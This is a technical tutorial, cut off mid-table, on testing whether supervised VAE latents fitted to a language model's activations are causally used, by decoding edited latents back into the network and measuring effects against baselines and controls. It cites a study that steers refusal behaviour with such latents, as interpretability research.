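# Testing supervised VAE latents by decoding edits back into a network's activations

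## Supervised autoencoders of network activations and what label accuracy leaves open

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together. One compresses data into a list of numbers, called latents, and the other rebuilds the data from them. The data are usually images or text, but they can also be the internal states of another neural network. If someone has labelled those states ("this review is positive", "this prompt is an attack"), training can push chosen latents to match the labels. A match doesn't show whether the original network uses what those latents measure. One way to find out is to change a single latent, decode the edited latents back into an internal state, let the original network continue from there, and check whether its output changes as expected from the label.

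Few researchers have run this test with a supervised VAE. In the most direct language-model example, *LatentGuard*, Shu, Li and Li (2025) trained one on the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B to control when the models refuse a request. They describe VAEs as underexplored in language-model safety, particularly with supervision from safety labels. Much of the other evidence comes from related methods and matters here only where it bears on the same test.

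### Activations

A neural network computes in layers. An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input. A language model has one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), typically with thousands of entries. Each layer takes the previous layer's vectors as its input, so what the later layers compute depends only on these vectors.

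An experimenter can therefore stop the network at a layer, put in a different vector and run the rest as usual. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, define a patched run as one in which the model computes its activations in the normal order, but a supplied value replaces the computed one at chosen layers and positions, "and the computation continues". In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

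The substitute in that example comes from a real run of the network on another input. The test of a supervised latent instead uses a decoder's output, which may be unlike anything the network has produced.

### The variational autoencoder

Suppose a language model has read a restaurant review and is about to complete the sentence "Overall, the meal was". Let h be its activation at the word "was" in some middle layer. A VAE for such activations has an encoder E, which turns h into latents z, and a decoder D, which turns z back into a vector of the same length as h.

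Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as a probabilistic model, and its encoder accordingly returns a distribution for each latent: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training the latent is a random draw from that distribution,

z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Suppose that for one review the encoder gives the first latent μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, and the noise comes out at 0.4. The decoder then receives 1.7. On the next pass over the same review it might receive 1.2. Because the noise enters as a separate ingredient, gradients can flow back through μ and σ, and ordinary gradient descent can train the encoder. After training, an experimenter usually leaves out the noise and takes the mean as E(h).

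The basic loss has two terms. The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, ‖h − D(z)‖². It is small when the latents hold enough information to restore the activation, including the tone of the review, its topic, the grammar of the unfinished sentence and whatever else the network had computed by that layer.

The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed target in which all the latents are independent standard normals. For a single latent it comes to

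KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

and the total is the sum over latents. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. For the review above, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, it is about 1.44. Without this term the encoder could shrink every σ to almost nothing and scatter the means far apart, and the decoder would have no training on the values in between. With it, the latents of different inputs overlap and share a common scale, which matters to anyone who later wants to move a latent and decode the result.

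If the KL term pulls the latents too strongly toward a standard normal, the encoder returns that same distribution for every input and the latents carry no information (posterior collapse). To prevent this, Shu and colleagues raise the term's weight gradually over 10,000 training steps. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a similar warm-up to fit VAEs without labels to language-model activations on prompts about concepts such as power-seeking.

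### Adding labels

Nothing in the basic loss makes any particular latent stand for sentiment. To arrange that, the designer splits the latents into supervised latents, each with a human label to predict, and residual latents, which carry whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the activation. The loss gains a term:

loss = α · reconstruction + γ · KL + β · label prediction.

The weights α, γ and β, which balance the loss terms, are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 in *LatentGuard*. The label term is binary cross-entropy. A sigmoid function converts each supervised latent into a probability between 0 and 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For example, a sentiment latent of 1.7 becomes a probability of 0.85 that the review is positive. The loss is then 0.17 if a human labelled the review positive and 1.87 if they labelled it negative.

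The label term pushes the latent of a positive review upwards without limit, while the KL term pulls it back towards zero. With σ at 0.5 and no noise, moving the mean from 1.5 to 3 would lower the label loss by about 0.15 and raise the KL term by about 3.4. With equal weights on the two terms, training is therefore unlikely to move the mean that far unless the extra range also improves the decoder's reconstruction.

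Shu and colleagues use 52 supervised latents and 2,000 residual ones. The supervised latents cover 30 categories of prompt (such as violence and terrorism), 21 attack strategies, and whether the prompt is benign. The residual part is large because 52 numbers could not reconstruct a transformer activation very accurately.

The label term only partly enforces this split. It requires the sentiment latent to contain sentiment, but it does not require the residual latents to be free of it, and it does not directly constrain the decoder. To keep label information out of the remaining latents, Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, trained an additional network to predict the label from those latents and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. *LatentGuard*'s loss has no such term.

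Researchers also disagree about what a supervised latent should hold. Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, object to latents that equal their labels, because a label such as "young" leaves out most of what makes a particular face look young. They give each label its own group of latents, and the classifier for that label takes only that group as input. A single sentiment latent may have the same weakness, since it can encode that a review is positive while the residual latents encode how it is positive.

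Other autoencoders have adopted the same division. *AlignSAE* (2025) applies it to a sparse autoencoder, which has a very large number of latents but activates only a few for any one input. It reserves labelled slots for concepts and leaves 10,000 or 100,000 free features for the rest. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses labels only after training, to choose which sparse latents to edit. Neither is a VAE, so neither has the KL term that keeps the latents on a common scale.

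### Traversals

A natural way to examine a latent in a trained VAE is a traversal, which means varying that latent over a range of values while holding the others fixed, and decoding each setting. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) does this with photographs of lemons. As one latent goes from −3.75 to 3.64, the decoded lemon changes size, and a person looking at the row of images can tell that the latent encodes how far the camera has zoomed in. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) also shows its traversals as one row of images per latent.

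Decoded activations can't be judged by inspection. Varying the sentiment latent from −2 to 2 in five steps produces five vectors of several thousand numbers each, and a reader can't tell from the numbers whether the last is more positive than the first. Because the vectors have meaning only when the network processes them, the experimenter has to insert each one at the layer the original activation came from (or add only the change that the edit caused), run the remaining layers, and record how likely the model is to finish the sentence with "great" or with "awful".

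Decoding an edited latent back into a network's activations also changes which system is being tested. In much of the VAE literature, the decoder produces the final text or image, so causal experiments on the latents examine the VAE itself. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes language VAEs such as Optimus, which uses the language model BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, so decoding an edited latent yields a sentence directly. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) sweeps each latent from −3 to 3 and measures how much the VAE's reconstruction changes.

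In *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) run the test closest in form to one on a network's activations. Their VAE is also the classifier, and it classifies handwritten digits from only one set of latents. They resample the other latents, decode a new image, feed it back into the same VAE and count how often the predicted digit stays the same. The classification depends on the first set of latents by construction. A separate network, however, is complete before a VAE is trained on its activations, and its computation doesn't pass through the latents until an experimenter routes it through them.

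### What label accuracy leaves open

Label accuracy is how well a supervised latent predicts its label on activations held out from training. It can be high. Shu and colleagues selected for editing only latents with a classification accuracy above 90%. (The attack labels came from a commercial firewall product, so for those latents the figure measures agreement with that product.) Such a result establishes that the activation contains information about the label in a form the encoder can extract. It is easy to slide from there to much stronger statements, and three need to be kept apart:

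- The latent predicts the label.
- Editing the latent changes the network's output.
- The network normally computes its output from what the latent reads.

In the restaurant review example, the sentiment latent might correctly classify 95% of held-out reviews, but raising it might not make the model write "great". Even if it does, the model's word choice on ordinary reviews might depend on another feature that correlates with sentiment.

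A latent can predict its label even when editing that information has little effect, so one can infer little about an edit's effect from the predictor's success. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict nested brackets, a task in which the relevant quantities are known exactly. A linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the activations, estimated how deeply nested each position was with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet removing the directions that the probe used caused no drop in the transformers' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, against 0.014 for a random link. These were two-layer models, and further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism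 does use depth and distance information when it forms that link, so it would be too strong to call the information unused.

The same gap appears in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranks sparse-autoencoder features by their alignment with a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. That is far more than chance would give, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those that most affected the answer.

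Whether an edit has an effect also depends on the output measured. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) passes every edit through two separate output networks, one for a particle's direction and one for the uncertainty of that estimate. It finds latents that reliably indicate a concept, but editing them doesn't change the direction output. Similarly, editing a sentiment latent might change a model's star rating of a restaurant but not its summary of the menu.

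A successful edit also does not reveal the network's normal computation. Hochman and colleagues traced which layers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For most of the facts they examined, they found at least one alternative set of layers that could produce the answer under intervention. These alternatives were longer and ran deeper than the path the model takes without intervention. An experimenter who found one would have a real causal effect but a wrong account of how the model ordinarily retrieves the fact. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a possibility more troublesome for decoded edits, in which an activation unlike any the network produces on real inputs switches on an otherwise inactive pathway and still yields exactly the output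 the experimenter predicted.

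## How an edited latent is decoded into the network and its effect measured

To find out whether a language model's next words depend on the sentiment latent, an experimenter takes eight steps:

1. Choose a layer and one or more token positions, using prompts set aside for this purpose.
2. Write down which output should change and in which direction, and which outputs should stay the same.
3. Run the network on a new prompt as far as the chosen layer and record the activation h.
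4. Encode it: z = E(h).
5. Set the supervised latent to a chosen value and leave the others alone. The edited set is z'.
6. Decode z' and insert the result at the same layer and position.
7. Run the remaining layers and record the output.
8. Compare the output with a baseline and with the prediction. Repeat with other prompts, other values and control edits.

Let F stand for the remaining layers and m for the outcome, for example the log-probability of "great" minus that of "awful". The causal effect of inserting an activation h' is then

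m(F(h')) − m(F(h₀)),

where h₀ is the baseline activation. There is more than one reasonable choice of h₀, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

The choice of layer matters because the activations that are easiest to reconstruct may not contain the concept. *AlignSAE* reports a mean squared reconstruction error of about 0.00007 at layer 0 of GPT-2 and 0.07 at layer 6, but the latents at layer 0 had no meaningful link to concepts.

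Token positions are harder to choose. If the experimenter edits only the last token, attention in later layers can still retrieve the original sentiment from earlier tokens. Editing every token prevents this but disturbs the network much more. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in how long to apply an edit, using a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They silenced one sparse-autoencoder feature per task, starting from situations in which the unedited robot always succeeded. Average success was 83.9% when they silenced the feature for ten steps near the end of a task, and 16.7% when they silenced it throughout.

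### Fixing the prediction

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) counts how often an edit changes an agent's chosen action at all and, separately, how often it changes the action to the intended one. It separates the two because almost any large edit changes something, so predicting only that the output will change is too weak.

When the model follows a known rule, an edit's effect can be predicted much more precisely. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then changed one hidden bit of the state inside the activation without changing the written text. If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% and 91% of held-out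 items in two versions of the task, against about 2% for comparable edits in other directions. When they swapped the upcoming move, the model's answer changed as the rule required, so the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards one fixed answer.

Sentiment follows no such exact rule, but the experimenter can still test the same edit with different questions. The edit should make the model more likely to complete "Overall, the meal was" with "great", to give five stars, and to answer "yes" when asked whether the reviewer would return. If the latent only promotes the word "great", the last two answers would not become more likely.

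### How far to move the latent

The KL term pulls latents towards a standard normal, but encoded data rarely fill that distribution evenly, so a value between −2 and 2 isn't necessarily safe. *LDC-VAE* (2021) compares 2,000 encoded images of handwritten digits with 2,000 draws from the standard normal and finds a clear mismatch. Some draws fall in regions that the decoder was never trained on. *CoVAE* (2025) calls this the prior hole problem and attributes much of the poor quality of VAE samples to it.

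The range of edited values should come from real activations. The experimenter encodes a few thousand held-out prompts, plots the values the latent takes, and keeps edits within, say, the 5th to 95th percentiles. Prompts similar to the one under test are better still, since a value common among long, angry reviews may never occur in short, polite ones.

Shu and colleagues instead set a latent to a multiple of an intervention strength, which they vary from 0 to 20. In their example the multiple is 2, so the top strength would put an attack latent at 40, whereas a standard normal variable almost never goes beyond 4. Strength 0 is also an edit, because it sets the chosen latents to zero whatever their values were before.

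The same setting can in fact be a mild edit for one prompt and an extreme one for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for edits to single neurons and similar components by using pairs of prompts with opposite labels. If a component has the value a on one prompt and b on its partner, with midpoint c = (a + b)/2, then setting it to v is a dose of

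λ = 2(c − v)/(b − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 puts the component halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In an invented example, the sentiment latent is 1.5 for a positive review and −0.5 for its negative twin. Setting the latent to zero is then a dose of −0.5, well within the natural range. For a lukewarm pair with values of 0.6 and 0.4, the same edit is a dose of −5. Averaging over both pairs would combine a moderate edit with one far outside the range of the data.

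Oversized edits can have effects that natural-sized ones don't. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen and a Llama model by adding a task vector, an average built from activations on prompts that demonstrate a task such as translating English into Spanish. At the strengths chosen on calibration prompts, the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) the size of the typical difference between the model's activations on correct and on scrambled demonstrations. They achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural size. The experiment covered one task and one layer per model, and the vectors didn't come from a decoder, but the same could happen with a latent pushed far outside its range. An effect that appears only outside that range is weak evidence about what the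 network does on ordinary prompts.

### Replacement edits and difference edits

There are two common ways to insert the decoded result. A replacement edit discards the original activation and uses D(z'), which is what Shu and colleagues do. A difference edit keeps the original and adds only the change caused by the latent. If r = h − D(z) is the reconstruction error, the two can be written as

replacement: h' = D(z') = h − r + [D(z') − D(z)]

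difference: h' = h + [D(z') − D(z)] = D(z') + r.

They differ by exactly r. A replacement edit therefore adds the reconstruction error to every result, even when the latent is left unchanged, and a numerically small error can ruin behaviour. When Jin and colleagues replaced the layer 24 activations of the robot model OpenVLA with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions that accounted for 99.8% of the variance, its success rate on simulated tasks fell from 68% to 0.2%. They attribute the collapse to OpenVLA's output format, which encodes each action as seven tokens with 256 possible values each, so a slight error can select the wrong value, and such errors accumulate as the robot moves.

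Jin and colleagues used the difference form for their actual edits, as did Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. The main advantage of this form is that the network receives exactly its original activation when z' = z. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture remains in the activation.

Both groups used sparse autoencoders with linear decoders, so raising a latent by one unit always adds the same vector to the activation. A VAE decoder is usually nonlinear, so the added vector depends on the latents' values before the edit. Suppose a simple decoder computes one entry of the activation as the product of the sentiment latent and a residual latent. Raising sentiment from 1 to 2 raises that entry by 3 if the residual latent is 3, and lowers it by 1 if the residual latent is −1. The same edit can therefore have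 opposite effects on different reviews, and the average effect may be near zero even though most individual effects are large. For this reason, the effects are worth examining prompt by prompt before averaging them.

The difference edit also retains the original review's error, r, which may not fit the new activation. If the VAE captured only part of the review's negative tone, r contains the rest, and the edit adds a positive reconstruction to it. The network may then respond weakly, or respond to a combination that it never produces itself. Running both kinds of edit takes little compute. If they agree, the conclusion doesn't depend much on r. If only the replacement edit has an effect, the missing error might be responsible, and substituting the unedited reconstruction will show whether it is.

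### Checking the autoencoder

The most important control for a replacement edit is to insert the unedited reconstruction, D(E(h)), and measure how much the output changes. Without this control, damage from the autoencoder is easily mistaken for an effect of the latent. In their main results, Shu and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model before and after the VAE edit but don't include an unedited reconstruction, so those results don't separate the autoencoder's damage from the latent's effect.

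Squared error alone can't replace this run, because it counts errors in every direction equally while the later layers may be sensitive to only a few. Among the robot models, a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance at one layer of OpenVLA left it with no successes at all. In a second model, π0.5, a reconstruction that explained only 95.9% left success at 97.2%, about the same as without the autoencoder. A language-model experimenter should compare the outputs directly, using the KL divergence between the next-token distributions:

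KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)],

where p(t) is the probability of token t from the original activation and q(t) its probability from the reconstruction. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so it also registers changes in words that the experimenter didn't think to track. (Some researchers train their autoencoders to match the network's outputs as well as its activations.)

Running the edit at zero strength tests the software. With a difference edit, setting z' = z should reproduce the original output almost exactly, and a larger difference points to a bug or a loss of numerical precision. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a zero-strength run to measure drift between the system that produced the original responses and the one used for the edits.

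The experimenter next checks whether the edit achieved the intended value by encoding the inserted activation again and reading off the latent. D(z') may not encode back to z'. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that ordinary VAEs do not consistently encode their own decoded samples. The training loss constrains the encoder on real data and hardly at all elsewhere. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a digit, it gradually drifted into something else. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that the best encoder does invert the decoder in the limit where the decoder's assumed noise goes to zero, but an experimenter can't assume that a particular VAE is close to that limit. If the latent was set to 2.0 and re-encodes as 0.9, the edit was less than half the intended size, and if the residual latents have moved too, it changed more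 than sentiment.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives checks of this kind from the general theory of causal models. An edit that requests the existing value should change nothing (composition), an edited image should have the requested value (effectiveness), and undoing the edit should restore the original (reversibility). *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also comparing several edits made one at a time with the same edits made all at once. All of these checks carry over to decoded activations, but the experimenter has to read the scores together, because an editor that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out.

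Monteiro and colleagues measure effectiveness with a separate predictor of the edited property, and they warn that this predictor must not rely on shortcuts. The same warning applies here because the VAE's encoder and decoder were trained together, so the encoder might classify a decoded activation as positive when nothing else would. A probe trained separately on real activations is a useful second check, although it shows only that the information can be read from the activation.

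### Checking what the effect means

Any large enough disturbance can change a network's output, so a matched random control estimates how much of an edit's effect comes from disturbance alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws random directions in a 2,048-dimensional activation space and scales each to the length of the intended edit. In that many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02), so the control contains almost none of the tested direction.

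Beating a random direction is fairly weak evidence that an edit's effect is specific, however. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the task vector achieved 0.54 of the reference effect, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of the same length, but three other meaningful vectors, including one for a different task, reached between 0.61 and 0.67. In Llama, by contrast, the task vector reached 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. For a supervised VAE, the experimenter can edit an unrelated latent, such as topic, as a control, using the same decoder and scaling the edit so that the activation changes by the same amount. With a replacement edit, the control also has the same reconstruction error.

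Two edits can be matched by their length or by how much they change the output, and the choice affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared edits that used different sparse codes for the same Llama activations, and measured whether each edit changed the model's choice between "is" and "are". Their reference edit reversed the choice on 175 of 304 new inputs. When they scaled an alternative edit to the same total length, it failed to reverse 11 of those 175 but reversed one other. When they scaled it to produce the same output KL, it agreed with the reference on every input. On a small set of 24 inputs about gendered pronouns, however, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Because the KL includes the answers under study, matching on it partly equalises the effect being compared. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the two answer tokens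 out of the KL, which brought the edits closer together on the verb task but further apart on pronouns. Until there is a settled rule, it seems sensible to report the control under both kinds of matching.

An edit can change the predicted output along with many other behaviours. Jin and colleagues picked features linked to events in one robot task, then suppressed them in that task and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the intended task and 17.3 on the other, so the effect was not specific to the intended task. The corresponding test for the sentiment latent is whether the edit leaves the model's answers about the restaurant's location, or about simple arithmetic, unchanged.

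Even the predicted output should be tested in more than one answer format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from multiple-choice questions, then reassigned the answer letters on held-out questions. The edit shifted the model more towards the old letter than towards the meaning it had stood for. If the letters had stayed fixed, this shift would have looked like a change of judgment.

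Comparing several edit sizes in both directions reveals another kind of false positive. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) steered a Llama model along a direction associated with wrong answers. Wrong answers made up 55% of responses at strength −2, 78% at −1, 53% with no edit, and 80% at both +1 and +2. Steering away from wrong answers at −1 raised the error rate almost as much as steering toward them, although comparing only −2 and +2 would suggest a 25-point effect in the expected direction. The paper reports its results as inconclusive. Raising a sentiment latent should make positive words more likely and lowering it should make them less likely, with larger changes for larger edits, at least within the latent's natural range. Outside that range, the response may flatten or reverse for reasons unrelated to the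 label.

All these measurements should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the latent, layer or edit size. With enough latents and layers, some combination will appear to work by chance. Shih and colleagues fixed their settings on calibration data and then measured the effects on 64 new prompts per model. Jin and colleagues repeated one set of edits from 100 new starting situations and with two newly trained autoencoders. The average drop in success stayed between 67 and 89 percentage points, so it didn't depend on one particular autoencoder. Training a second VAE from a different random seed would provide the same check for a supervised latent.

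### A worked example with three baselines

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter predicts that raising the sentiment latent will make the model more likely to complete a sentence with a positive word. The experimenter uses replacement edits throughout.

| Activation inserted | Probability of a positive word |
|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.70 |
| Unedited reconstruction | 0.55 |
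| Matched random edit | 0.60 |
| Edit of the sentiment latent | 0.80 |

The edit raised the probability by 0.10 relative to the original activation. This is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the edit to control the model, because their alternative is to leave the model alone. But it is a misleading measure of the latent, because it combines the latent's effect with a loss of 0.15 from the reconstruction. If the reconstruction had lowered the probability to 0.40, an equally effective latent would have raised it only to 0.65, and the edit would have seemed to make the model more negative.

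The rise from the unedited reconstruction is 0.25. Both runs pass through the autoencoder, so this difference comes from changing the latent. However, the reconstruction loses a little detail from the original activation, and the latent could matter less if that detail were present.

Editing the latent raised the probability by 0.20 more than a random edit of the same size did. The random edit itself raised it by 0.05, perhaps because disturbing the activation makes the model fall back on common words, many of which are positive. A single random edit isn't enough to attribute the extra 0.20 to this latent. The latent edit's probability of 0.80 would stand out clearly if twenty random edits gave probabilities between 0.54 and 0.64, but not if they ranged from 0.40 to 0.85.

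With a difference edit, the original and unedited baselines would both be 0.70, because leaving the latent unchanged returns the original activation. The experimenter would still need the random control and would have to measure the edited probability again, since it might not be 0.80.

### When the edit has no effect

If the probability stays at 0.55 after the edit, we need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.

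When an edit has no effect, the decoder may be at fault. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a difference edit to copy the values of five latents from a donor prompt into another prompt, to see whether GPT-2 would switch to the donor's verb form. With standard sparse autoencoders, it did not switch on any of 512 prompts with any of three training seeds. With two corrected kinds of autoencoder, the same procedure worked on an average of 9% and 7% of prompts. Those rates are low, but they show that the earlier failure was evidently due to the autoencoder and not to GPT-2.

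The edit may have been in the wrong place. In the task-vector experiment, Shih and colleagues also inserted the model's own activation, taken from a prompt with correct demonstrations, at one layer and one token. Inserting the correct activations at all remaining layers gave the right answer on all 64 prompts, but the single insertion had less than 2% of that effect. A decoded activation is unlikely to do better at a site where a real one has almost no effect.

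This suggests inserting, as a positive control, a real activation from a review with the opposite label at the same layer and positions. If that doesn't change the output, the null result is weak evidence about the latent. If it does change the output but the decoded edit doesn't, the most likely cause is the decoder or the size of the edit. The two reviews need to be closely matched, because their activations also differ in ways other than sentiment. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* acknowledges that its model had no steering direction known to work, which made this comparison impossible.

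An edit can show no effect solely because of its size. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, two of seven runs showed exactly no effect at a fixed strength. Scaling the strength in proportion to the size of each model's activations removed the zeros, but the resulting effects were too erratic to interpret.

Later components could also cancel most of the effect of an edit to a latent, even if the edit changes something the network uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual attention heads across several models, although the amount of compensation varies and the process is noisy.

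Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components don't switch on in response to damage. Many of them already oppose the main signal in the unedited network, in proportion to its strength. They describe the contribution of a later component r to the output as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose applied to the main component, "own" is what r contributes independently of it, and γ is a fixed slope. A negative slope makes r a counterweight. Suppose a main signal adds 2.0 to the margin between "true" and "false", and a counterweight subtracts 0.8 in proportion to it. Removing the signal costs 2.0 but also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by only 1.2. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components that the main ones could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses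 at intermediate doses fairly well. The study covered a single task and chose components whose weights already pointed to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be much lower elsewhere.

A model can also compensate in the text it generates. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds that weak steering has little effect and strong steering produces incoherent text, while at intermediate strengths a model may go off topic and then correct itself. An experimenter who scores only the finished answer could miss an effect that was obvious in its first few words.

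As these alternatives are ruled out, it becomes more likely that a null result occurs because the network doesn't use the information, but only for the tested edit. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering along the direction of a hallucination probe corrected none of the errors in models of several designs and sizes. It concluded that the probe's directions are not control points under direct steering, but left open whether some other circuit could correct the errors. A null result for the sentiment latent would be stronger evidence if a real activation from the opposite review raised the probability of a positive word by 0.30 at the same site, while a decoded edit whose requested value had been confirmed changed it by no more than 0.02.

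## Why a latent can predict a label that the network does not use

A latent that predicts its label perfectly may have no effect on the output, even when the decoder, the layer and the edit size are sound. The formula for a small edit shows why.

Write the latents as z = (s, w), where s is the supervised latent and w stands for all the residual ones. Raising s by a small amount δ changes the decoded activation by about δ · ∂D/∂s, a vector with one entry for each entry of h. The outcome m responds through its gradient ∇m, which lists how much m rises per unit of each entry. By the chain rule,

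change in m ≈ δ · ∇m · ∂D/∂s = δ · Σᵢ (∂m/∂hᵢ)(∂Dᵢ/∂s).

The network determines ∇m and the decoder determines ∂D/∂s. The encoder appears in neither factor. It only supplies the latents at which the decoder's derivative is evaluated, and if the decoder is linear, even that makes no difference. Label accuracy, by contrast, depends on the encoder and not on the decoder. So two autoencoders can have the same label accuracy and completely different effects. (The formula covers both kinds of edit, with the gradient taken at h for a difference edit and at D(z) for a replacement edit. A large edit is the sum of many small ones, with both factors recalculated along the way.)

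Good reconstruction ties the decoder to the whole encoder, not only to the part that computes the supervised latent s. Suppose an autoencoder has as many latents as the activation has entries and rebuilds every activation perfectly. Then ∂D/∂s must be the direction along which s rises by one unit while every residual latent stays constant. For an activation with 4,000 entries, s sets one condition on this direction, and the residual latents, which the label term doesn't constrain, set the other 3,999.

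### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

If the outcome is the probability of a set of words, the same product splits into three factors that can be measured separately. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive the split for any small change v in an activation. For a supervised latent, v is δ · ∂D/∂s. Let c be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Let Jv be the change that v causes in the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities p. To first order,

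change in the concept's probability = σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(c) · corrₚ(c, Jv),

where σₚ and corrₚ are a standard deviation and a correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.

The edit's capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how much the edit changes the logits relative to one another. It is zero if they all rise equally. Responsiveness, σₚ(c), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability before the edit, so it is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. The correlation, called alignment, is positive when the edit mostly raises the logits of the concept's own words.

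Suppose "great" has a probability of 0.2 and an edit raises only its logit, by a small δ. The capacity is 0.4δ, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 1, so the probability rises by their product, 0.16δ. If "great" had started at 0.01, the same edit would have raised its probability by only 0.0099δ. If the edit instead raised only the logit of "awful", which has a probability of 0.1, the probability of "great" would fall by 0.02δ.

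The formula is exact only for tiny edits, so Shafran and Geva tested whether it also explains larger ones. They used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept they added a fixed direction, the difference between the model's average activation on texts that express the concept and on neutral texts. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction made its words less likely.

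Responsiveness depends on the prompt and the concept's words, so improving the latent cannot raise it. At strengths that left the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A null result for a sentiment latent therefore means little on a prompt where the model is about to write a street address.

Alignment is harder to achieve because the best direction for a concept changes with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the current one. A nonlinear decoder could in principle do better than a fixed vector, since its ∂D/∂s changes with the residual latents, but the usual loss has no term that trains it to produce the right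 direction for each prompt.

### Two autoencoders for one network

A network with two activation entries can show the problem. Let h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The output is 2h₁, so the network does not use h₂. In the restaurant example, let h₁ measure how enthusiastic a review's wording is and h₂ how much the reviewer liked the meal, since the two usually agree. The human labels describe the reviewer's opinion of the meal, so the supervised latent is s = h₂.

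The autoencoder needs one residual latent to rebuild both entries, and there is more than one way to choose it.

| | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual latent w | h₁ − 0.8h₂ | h₁ |
| Decoded h₁ | w + 0.8s | w |
| Decoded h₂ | s | s |
| Change in h₁ when s goes from −1 to 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Change in the output | 3.2 | 0 |

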